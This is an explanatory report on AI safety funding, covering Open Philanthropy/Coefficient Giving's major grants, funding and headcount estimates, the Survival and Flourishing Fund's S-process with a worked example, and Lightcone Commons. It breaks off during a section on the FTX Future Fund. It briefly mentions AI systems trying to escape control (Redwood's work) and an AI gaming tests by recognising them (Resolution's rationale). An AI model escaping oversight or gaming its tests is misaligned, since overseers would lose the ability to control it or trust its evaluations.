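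Karnofsky himself saw a risk that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber", in which its closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced its opinion of the cause. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a press account from 2016, credits the Future of Life Institute with partly winning him over. In *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. He called this approach "hits-based" giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. A committee that had to agree on everything would rarely make such bets, but the approach also makes the choice of research depend on a few people's tastes.

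### Berkeley, OpenAI and Georgetown

The first large grant went to an academic, Stuart Russell. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for a Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he would lead at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), Russell was more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research and give newcomers a place to learn. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, but he did not plan to announce a centre without much more money, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely funder. The case that the money made a difference is therefore stronger than for most grants.

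The staff also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation among Open Philanthropy's advisors. In January 2021 the funder renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). That more than doubled the annual rate, from $1.1 million to $2.4 million.

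The next grant was much larger and harder to defend. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that the benefits would come mainly from the partnership, not the money. Its staff reasoned that if transformative AI came early, a leading laboratory would have far more influence than any group that only studied risk. As a board member, Karnofsky could press for work on alignment and future policy.

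The staff were right about OpenAI's importance. It is much less clear whether a board seat made the laboratory safer, and some critics think OpenAI has done more harm than good by speeding up the race to build powerful AI. OpenAI had other large sources of income and would probably have grown without the grant, so any credit or blame depends mostly on what Karnofsky did on the board.

The grant also shows how close the funder was to its grantees. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this on the grant's page and listed existing informal relationships among the reasons to expect good communication. Karnofsky had similarly argued in 2016 that Open Philanthropy's networks made it unusually well placed to avoid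 doing harm in a difficult field. That is a fair reason to consult such people, but friends may be poor judges of each other's work. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic, and Moskovitz was among its early investors. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures with its grants and began handling them internally, so outsiders could no longer see how common such ties are.

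The third grant was for work on government policy. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority. A country that leads in AI is still exposed to accidents with its own systems, and to arms races in which each side feels pressure to strike first. CSET was meant to give officials better technical advice. Helen Toner, one of its founding staff, had worked at Open Philanthropy and later joined OpenAI's board.

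Open Philanthropy listed several ways the grant could fail. The advice might be premature, or the attention might provoke regulation before anyone knew what good regulation would look like. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if the centre's director, Jason Matheny, left. Matheny went to the White House in early 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38,920,000. Including the original grant and an $8 million grant from January 2021, the total is $101.9 million. CSET described the later increase as $42 million, and by then it had more than 50 full-time staff.

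By March 2019, Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to reduce risks from AI, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. The three grants to Berkeley, OpenAI and Georgetown account for about four-fifths of that.

### The recent totals and the public database

Giving stayed modest for several years after that. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the 2023 figure at about $46 million. Giving then rose quickly. The head of this work reported in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that the funder had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building. It was on track for over $1 billion in 2026 and had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity, which received more than $150 million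 in the first part of 2026.

Anyone who adds up the grants on the funder's website gets different numbers. Manifund did this for the two funds that pay for most of the AI work:

| | 2025 | 2026, as listed in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund | $324.3 million (189 grants) | $240.6 million (75 grants) |
| Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund | $85.0 million (43 grants) | $46.3 million (13 grants) |
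| Both funds | $409.3 million | $286.9 million |
| Coefficient Giving's own figure | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |

The database total for 2025 is higher than the funder's own count, probably because the second fund also pays for work outside AI safety. The 2026 total is far too low. For most of the year, the two funds together show less than the funder committed in August alone. Several of the largest grants were missing, including $160 million for a new organisation called Resolution and over $70 million for Redwood Research. Staff also add grants late and change their dates or categories. In about two weeks in September 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. The funder's own series is therefore the better guide to growth, although outsiders can't reproduce it.

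Money committed in one year may also be spent over several. Redwood, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape it, will spend its grant over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, received $68 million for three years. Together the two grants add more than $138 million to the total for 2026 but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. Even if the funder commits less in 2027, the organisations it supports could still be growing.

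### Fewer signatures and larger grants

In 2016 Karnofsky wanted Open Philanthropy to seek a lot of advice and reflect at length before making any major grant. He noted that it would not have joined the Future of Life Institute's competition if its own non-technical staff had been choosing the winners. Open Philanthropy later reviewed the competition in detail.

Grantmaking is now much faster. Most grants begin with the funder's own research, although it also issues public calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) appealed to machine-learning researchers by pointing to steady progress in AI and the risk of systems pursuing "goals that no one gave them". A staff member investigates each proposal, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient Giving shortened the investigations and removed steps that caused delay,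 especially for proposals it considered clearly good enough. It approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation.

The grants are also larger. By September, more than half of the grants over $20 million that the funder had ever made for global catastrophic risks dated from 2026. Its staff encourage organisations they trust to ask for more, particularly for computing power and for salaries that compete with those at AI companies. They still reject many good proposals so they can concentrate on the biggest bets.

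This reverses the usual relationship between a charity and its donor, with good reason. An organisation that spends months on applications does less research, and FHI's 308 emails about one small grant show how much time procedure can waste. But fewer people have a chance to notice a mistake. Manifund counted 43 grantmaking staff on teams focused on AI. If they commit $1 billion in a year, each is responsible for about $23 million on average. Coefficient Giving named staff time as its main constraint, as Karnofsky had done ten years earlier, and said it was hiring aggressively. In mid-October its careers page listed no open positions, though people could send a general expression of interest.

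### Resolution and Project Tailwind

Resolution, a new research organisation, is the clearest example of the new approach. It is led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its $160 million grant is Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety and nearly equals the funder's total commitments to the field in 2024. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

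Irving's team wants stronger evidence that an AI system is safe than good behaviour in tests. It plans to use current AI models to help develop alignment theory, and to combine the theory with small and medium-sized experiments. The argument for doing this now is that AI systems have become capable of useful theoretical work, and that theory offers more ways to check the results. An AI can raise a test score without making anything safer, for example by learning to recognise the test, whereas a proof is either valid or not. But a valid proof can still rest on assumptions that don't hold for real systems, a weakness shared by Benja Fallenstein's 2015 work on simplified agents. The experiments may help expose bad assumptions. Resolution also considers it useful to uncover obstacles that show why alignment is hard.

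Superintelligence is the explicit reason for this grant. Resolution wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the next few years and called aligning it "the project of our time". In 2012 Karnofsky was almost sure that theories of Friendly AI would not matter. The organisation he later led has now made its biggest safety grant to a group whose work is partly theoretical. However, the group has much better AI models to study and work with than anyone had in 2012.

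Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind on 9 September 2026 to address problems that no existing organisation is working on. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries whose failures can hurt people. Aviation has accident investigators, medicine has regulators for drug trials, and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had no equivalents. The funder is looking for "philanthropic founders" to build them. It has published a list of organisations it wants to exist, employs talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals. It particularly hopes to attract people now working at leading AI companies.

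According to Manifund, the money comes in three stages: $200,000 to $2 million to begin, then $2 million to $20 million, and finally $20 million to over $200 million for expansion. Investors in technology companies also provide money in stages, but a company that fails to find customers runs out of money. A non-profit with one large donor can continue for as long as the donor is satisfied. Tailwind therefore depends heavily on the funder's willingness to stop supporting organisations that don't work, which is harder when the funder's staff helped to create them.

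### The reasons for the hurry

The funder's main reason is that transformative AI may arrive sooner than its staff used to expect, possibly within a few years. To explain the change, the head of its AI work cited rapid progress in AI abilities, programs that write software by themselves, the revenue growth of AI companies and her own daily use of AI. Claire Zabel now leads a team that plans for an early arrival, while the other AI teams prepare for a range of dates. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the forecasts are uncertain but argued that most of the work would be worth doing even if they are wrong. Events since 2016 support the change of view, and Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 now looks too low.

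The second reason is that new donors may be coming. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Alexander Berger, the chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November. The figure covers every kind of charity, so AI safety would get only part of it. Organisations need time to hire and plan, and a group that starts to expand in 2026 can use new money well in 2028, so on this reasoning a dollar given now is worth more than one given in two years.

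The argument is sound if organisations can use the money, which FHI could not do with much of its 2018 grant. There is also a risk that the new donors won't appear, in which case organisations that grew in expectation of them will need even more from the funder they already depend on.

### How large the field has become

Nobody has measured AI safety spending in the same way throughout its history. The best available estimates count different things:

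| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of MIRI and FHI |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Budgets, including the first company safety teams |
| 2016 | $6.5 million | Budgets of about 45 projects and teams |
| 2017 | About $9 million | The same, partly forecast |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Giving by effective altruist donors |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy alone |
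| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving alone |
| 2025 | $510–570 million | Eight donors and funds |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Expected giving by 13 donors and funds |

At face value, the figures show that the field's funding grew about a thousandfold in 12 years, doubling roughly every 14 months. The work itself grew less, because the early rows estimate what organisations spent in a year, while the late ones include money promised for several years. The totals depend just as much on what counts as safety funding. The estimate for 2017 includes only $450,000 for OpenAI, the assumed cost of its few safety researchers. Open Philanthropy began paying OpenAI $10 million a year that same year, and counting that grant as safety funding would more than double the 2017 total.

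The last two rows are sums of figures that Manifund collected. The 2025 total is a range because Coefficient Giving's own figure for its part is $351 million, while the database's is $409 million. The 2026 total is less reliable, because $550 million of it consists of $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, a $200 million target that the advisory group Longview Philanthropy has removed from its website, and an upper limit of $100 million that the Swiss foundation Macroscopic set for all its causes. The totals also count some money twice when one fund gives to another, but they leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves.

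Manifund's *Trace*, a database that combines tax filings, funders' lists and recipients' announcements, should eventually give a more consistent series. When it opened to the public in 2026, it had recorded $2.8 billion of AI safety funding dating back to 2003. But AI software assigned most of its subject labels, and its compilers guessed the totals of funders that publish none. Recent years are also hard to interpret because some funders report their grants early in the year and others late, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion of *Historical EA funding data* (2025).

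Headcounts are rougher still. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, around 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The 2025 figure comes from a list of 115 entries. Its compiler used an AI tool to search for organisations, then estimated their staff from their websites. The list includes one organisation twice, with 10 employees in one entry and 40 in the other. It lists 10 people at Russell's centre at Berkeley, but a member of the centre counted about 18. It also leaves out many Chinese groups and professors who study safety without using the label. Other entries may be too high, because the compiler had to guess what share of the staff at broader institutes works on AI safety.

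The same list implies that the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year from 2010, but its figures for the early years are unreliable. It seems to give each organisation its present size in every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2014, although the budget estimates show no safety spending there that year. If the early counts are too high, the true growth rate was above 21%.

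No comparable count exists for 2026. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish research fellowships that year, about twice the field's workforce in 2025, although many will not find jobs in the field. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Coefficient Giving can take some credit for this growth. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists BlueDot Impact courses that had trained over 4,500 people, and MATS, a research programme that reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving funded both. But people who apply to such programmes are already interested in the subject, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 drew in many others, so the 80% figure does not show how many careers the funding changed.

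Funding has grown faster than staff. Dividing the 2025 total by the headcount gives around half a million dollars per person, even though companies and governments pay some of those people. Multi-year grants and expensive computing explain part of this high figure, and the headcount is probably too low. The figure is also consistent with the funder's complaint that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

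The field is still tiny compared with AI development. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned around $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. That is about 400 times the estimate for AI safety spending. The comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending, because most of the $740 billion pays for buildings and equipment that serve customers, and some of it has nothing to do with AI.

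Coefficient Giving preferred to compare AI safety with climate change, another global risk. It put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. This implies that donors gave $450–750 million to AI safety in 2024. The largest donor gave $168 million, which is hard to reconcile with that total unless the estimate covers many more donors or a much broader field. If climate giving has stayed level, it is between five and eight times AI safety giving in 2026. Neither ratio proves that AI safety needs more money, since that also depends on how large the risks are and what extra spending would achieve.

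### One funder's judgement

In 2025 Coefficient Giving provided around 70% of the money in Manifund's list. When one organisation provides so much of the money, an idea its staff dislike may find no other funder, and researchers have a reason to work on what they expect it to fund. Coefficient Giving accepted much of this criticism. It described itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and said others could correct the two organisations' blind spots. It admitted it had been slow to recognise that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had funded some of that work in the meantime.

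Good Ventures also chooses not to support some projects, including some conservative groups working on AI policy. Those groups benefit from donors who share their politics, and a wider range of donors might also weaken the political attacks on Coefficient Giving's influence. Coefficient Giving's solution is to recruit more donors. It estimated that the opportunities it could recommend to them were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. It made this claim in an appeal for donors and did not publish the calculation, but it is plausible that these opportunities are more cost-effective, because the new donors can fund what Good Ventures will not.

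Part of the benefit comes from the limits many organisations set on the share of their budget that comes from Good Ventures. Suppose a policy group wants no more than half its budget to come from Good Ventures and has raised $2 million elsewhere. It can accept at most $2 million from Good Ventures. If a new donor gives $500,000, the group can accept another $500,000 from Good Ventures, which in effect doubles the new donor's gift.

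In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often hesitant to provide too high a proportion of an organisation's money, and it gave OpenAI's other income as one reason it was comfortable making a large grant. It has not always followed this principle. In 2026, as Coefficient Giving, it became Resolution's only funder. Every organisation needs a first funder, and Resolution plans to raise money from others once it has results. Until then, it could have to close if Coefficient Giving changed its mind about funding it.

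Whether the problem is shrinking in 2026 depends on three uncertain amounts in Manifund's figures, from the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic. The funder's share falls to 54% if they are included and rises to 77% if they are not.

More donors also don't guarantee more points of view. Coefficient Giving advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety, and if they follow its recommendations, the same staff choose where more of the money goes. Its policy of keeping no shares by default in the AI companies it invests in removes a financial conflict of interest, but doesn't reduce the staff's influence over funding. Moskovitz did more to address this in 2026, when he put $29 million into a grant round run by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators do not work for Coefficient Giving.

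## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn ties his giving to fear of extinction more openly than the field's other large donors. He supported MIRI in its early years and paid for the Puerto Rico conference. His website gives the reason that "literally everyone under the age of 60 is personally at risk" from AI (quoted in Shapira, 2026, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). Much of his funding goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded in 2019, which recruits outside evaluators to advise him on what to support.

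By autumn 2026 the fund had organised about $216 million of giving, according to Manifund. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reported about $150 million for more than 300 projects. Most of the difference comes from the 2026 grant round.

### What Tallinn wants to pay for

Tallinn sorts work on extinction risk into restrictive and constructive efforts. The restrictive ones would limit what AI developers may do:

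- certification of large data centres
- speed limits on training runs, the long computations that produce new models
- liability laws
- labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a human or a machine
- committees that can veto the large-scale release of a model
- global off-switches

Nearly all of these need governments to act. A donor can pay people to design an off-switch or draft a liability bill, but he can't make a company accept either. Companies could also ignore a veto committee that had no legal power. Liability is the least suited to the risk of extinction because no one could sue afterward, whereas certificates and speed limits would apply beforehand.

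The constructive efforts prepare for the possibility that powerful AI arrives anyway. They include AI that helps people think together, safety standards with risks expressed in numbers people can read, and "protective moralities", values that might lead even an uncontrollable AI to treat people well. Controls built into computer chips also count as constructive, although a chip that shuts itself down is close to an off-switch. Shapira, an evaluator for the fund in 2026, also noticed this overlap.

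In 2024, the fund distributed $4.1 million through a separate competition for such chips. It has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that inspect one another's security, under independent supervision, before releasing models. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other donors give twice the additional amount.

### The S-process

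The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". It works roughly like this, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and its instructions for applicants:

1. An organisation fills in an application, which also requests a Speculation Grant, a faster and usually smaller payment. About 40 people have budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for these grants. A successful applicant is guaranteed a place in the next round.
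2. Evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, draw a curve for each application they assess. The curve gives the value of one more dollar at every level of funding. It usually falls, because the first $100,000 might keep a project alive while the fifth only makes it a little bigger.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, stating how much he values letting each of them direct one more dollar.
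5. Software combines the two sets of curves and simulates many ways of dividing the money.
6. The donor makes final adjustments, and the fund publishes the recommended grants.

Most of the screening happens in the first step. Evaluators can add an application that got no Speculation Grant, but more than 95% of the applications they assessed in past rounds had one. A round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whereas most Speculation Grants arrive within a month of approval.

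### An example with two evaluators

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ann and Ben, equally. A policy group, a training course and a mathematician have applied. Ann and Ben score each further $50,000 from 0 to 10:

| Evaluator and applicant | First $50,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: policy group | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Ann: training course | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Ann: mathematician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
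| Ben: policy group | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben: training course | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben: mathematician | 9 | 8 | 7 |

In a simplified version of the simulation, Ann and Ben take turns spending $50,000 on whichever option they score highest, counting what the other has already spent. Ann starts with the policy group and Ben picks the mathematician. Ann then chooses the training course, because its first $50,000 scores 9 and the policy group's second $50,000 scores 8. Ben funds the mathematician again, Ann goes back to the policy group, and Ben funds the mathematician a third time.

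The mathematician ends up with half the money, although Ann thinks the work is worthless. If the donor averaged the scores instead, the mathematician would get nothing:

| Applicant | Taking turns | Averaging the scores | Taking turns, with Ann trusted twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy group | $100,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Training course | $50,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Mathematician | $150,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

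The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator, even if they don't excite everyone, according to an abstract of its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. Karnofsky defended hits-based giving on similar grounds.

But the design also leaves out some useful information. If Ann thought the mathematician's work was dangerous, and not just worthless, the outcome would be the same unless she could persuade Ben or the donor. Evaluators also have a reason to give low scores to projects they expect others to fund. Ben might think the policy group is the best of the three, but if he expects Ann to pay for it, he can score it low and save his turns for the mathematician.

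The fund partly balances this with the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. It helps applicants with broad but mild support. In 2025 it accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research organisation FAR AI.

By contrast, three evaluators on one panel supplied 97% of MIRI's $1,607,000 grant that year, and the simulated evaluator supplied nothing. Two of the six evaluators on the main panel, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI and could not recommend money for it because of this conflict of interest.

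### Growth since 2019

The fund announces an estimate before each round and a total afterwards. Adding up the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, along with the two most recent years, gives this series:

| Year | Estimate | Total distributed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
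| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026, main round | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. The fund's own chart, which apparently excludes that money, shows $33 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024. The increase may have come from a committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

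No round has fallen short of its funding estimate, and most have exceeded the top of the estimated range. Donors can see the applications and the evaluators' opinions before setting a budget, and they seem to have liked what they saw. Applicants can therefore treat the estimates as cautious.

### The 2025 round

In 2025 twelve evaluators recommended 88 grants totaling $34.33 million, an average of $390,000 each. About $29 million, or 86%, went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Biosecurity got about $2.5 million, and the rest went to subjects including fertility, longevity and forecasting. Tallinn's main concern is extinction, but his evaluators are free to recommend work that interests them even if it has little to do with that concern.

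The largest grant, $2,035,000, went to the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how AI might develop. Two organisations that focus mainly on law, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the Legal Safety Lab, together received $251,000, less than 1% of the total. That share understates Tallinn's support for new rules, because policy groups received much more, including $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute alone.

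Of the $34.33 million, $9.7 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute too. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the simulation. MIRI accepted one for $1,392,000, or 87% of its grant. The fund hoped that pledges would make organisations less dependent on it. It also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for donors who wanted to go beyond Tallinn's budget.

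The Speculation Grants offer a rare check on the evaluators because two groups of people judged the same applicants. The groups sometimes disagreed widely, though the amounts don't show which was right. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already received $235,000 when the evaluators recommended $85,000, and the Secure AI Project had received $520,000 when they recommended $383,000. Over all such cases, the early payments exceeded the recommendations by $590,000, which is small next to the total.

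### The 2026 round

In 2026 the evaluators recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, and the average grant rose to $549,000. Tallinn's share was $34.10 million, almost the same as the year before. All of the growth came from the second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who provided $29.03 million.

The fund divides its evaluators into tracks. Six serve on the Main Track, and three each on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help people who have little power. It created the two smaller tracks in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026). The money has not followed the fund's expectations:

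| Track | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $3.58 million | none | $10.40 million |

In 2026, the Freedom Track directed about half of all the money, nearly eight times the top of the fund's estimate for the track. Each of its three evaluators was responsible for an average of $10.4 million, compared with $2.2 million for an evaluator on the Main Track. Under the S-process, this means the donors chose to rely on those three much more than the fund had expected.

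Evaluators can recommend any application in the round, whatever track it was meant for, so it does not follow that half the money went to projects about freedom. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million. Applications flagged for that track, including those flagged for both tracks, received $11.82 million from all the evaluators together, so at least $2.17 million of the money directed by the Freedom Track's evaluators must have gone to other applications.

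The fund also opened three smaller rounds in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million for each. It connected all three to AI, arguing, for example, that the way people treat animals now may influence how AI systems treat other beings later, and that people with enhanced intelligence might keep pace with machines.

### What went wrong in 2026

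In the main round, Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, refused to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended. Manifund quotes the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, as admitting in September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI.

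The company announced the results on 30 September. Three days later the fund publicly withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He kept a Speculation Grant that the fund had already paid, but the donors would not pay the rest. In 2025 the fund had recommended $258,000 for his research, so it apparently objected to his statements rather than his work.

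These disputes follow partly from the design of the S-process. Because it lets one enthusiast fund a project, it will sometimes fund things that other people involved find harmful or embarrassing, and it gives them no formal way to object. The company therefore objected from outside the process, after the evaluators had done their work. It may have had good reasons in each case, but evaluators can't plan around a rule they haven't been told about.

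The fund now has an Advisory Organizations Panel, whose nine members review grants when people disagree about whether the grants would do more good than harm. The company asked the members to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The company says that the panel can't approve or veto anything, and that the company's earlier messages wrongly suggested it could.

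The only four public members are the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, the Foundation for American Innovation, and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The first three received about $2 million from the fund in 2025, and Estonian World describes Tallinn as a board member of the Center for AI Safety. Such organisations know the field well, but they are judging groups that compete with them for the same money.

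### How little time evaluators have

Most of the evaluators have other jobs. The writer Scott Alexander, for instance, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* that he would help with the 2026 round while postponing his own grant programme. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has now served four times, struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. There were plenty by 2024, and more good ones in 2025 than the fund could support.

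In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) called the process "highly time constrained". He worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. The S-process can weigh evaluators' opinions very precisely, but those opinions are limited by how much the evaluators know. Mowshowitz advised readers who wanted to give substantial sums to do their own research.

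Coefficient Giving's staff work on grants full-time and can investigate them more deeply. But each is responsible for over four times as much money as each of the fund's twelve evaluators, who averaged $5.3 million in 2026. Neither method requires many people to agree on a grant, and at the fund one determined evaluator may be enough to secure one.

Coefficient Giving makes grants faster than the fund but mostly finds its own grantees, whereas the fund takes open applications. The fund also publishes how much each track recommended for each organisation, so outsiders can see part of how it reached its decisions. A small organisation unknown to Coefficient Giving is probably better off starting with the fund, especially if it can get a Speculation Grant while it waits.

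### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that adapts the S-process for any number of donors to use together. He heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which had helped develop the fund's software and received $1,311,000 from the fund in 2025. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz called the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea, though he is one of its paid evaluators.

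The platform is meant to solve a problem that the S-process does not. An investor wants to be first into a good company, because early shares are cheap. Lightcone Commons points out that charitable donors would rather be last, because they can spend their own money on things only they care about if someone else pays for the projects everyone likes. Ben had the same reason to leave the policy group to Ann.

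The platform splits the cost in proportion to each donor's budget for the round. Suppose one donor has $10 million and is willing to fund a project up to $90,000, while another has $5 million and would go up to $120,000. They share the first $90,000 two to one, paying $60,000 and $30,000. The second donor covers the last $30,000 alone, so each pays $60,000. A donor who conceals an interest in the project can still save money, so the rule works only if donors are fairly honest. The platform describes the rule as imperfect but good enough.

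Habryka also removed several of the fund's requirements. Applicants no longer need a Speculation Grant to compete on equal terms, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. The platform has no tracks, and no donor or evaluator can block a grant that another wants to make. Nobody has to negotiate with an advisory panel, but a single willing donor can fund a harmful project.

New evaluators should expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours on their first round. Someone who spent 50 hours on 200 applications would have 15 minutes for each, so it makes sense to let evaluators specialise. Donors pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, and two percentage points of that go to the evaluators. On $45 million in grants, the evaluators' share would be $900,000, or $60,000 each if split equally among fifteen. The pay may encourage evaluators to spend more time on the work, but it also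 gives them a reason to recommend what donors already want to fund, because they earn nothing if no donor follows them.

Habryka initially expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by November the platform expected about $45 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz had offered about $5 million. The platform has since decided the grants, including $275,000 for the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, and plans to hold a round every month.

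Tallinn and Moskovitz now pay for both the fund and Lightcone Commons, and at least three people, Mowshowitz, Alexander and Soares, have evaluated grants for both. An applicant the fund rejects can try again at Lightcone Commons, but some of the same people may read the application.

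## Dependence on a few fortunes, from FTX to AI-company shares

For most of 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was AI safety's third very rich donor, alongside Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. He provided most of the money for the FTX Future Fund, which opened in late February. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. The field now expects far more money from people and institutions that own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so its budget could again depend on the fate of one or two companies.

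### What the Future Fund paid for

The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported in June that it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, all meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI accounted for 76 of them and $20 million, or 15% of the money. Effective altruism ($34 million) and work on pandemics and other catastrophes ($30 million) both got more. The staff were testing three ways of finding projects:

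| Method | All grants | AI grants |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 ($31 million) | 60 ($11 million) |
| Open call | 69 ($26 million) | 15 ($5 million) |
| Chosen by staff | 25 ($73 million) | 1 (about $4 million) |

(The last AI figure is what remains after subtracting the other two from the total.)

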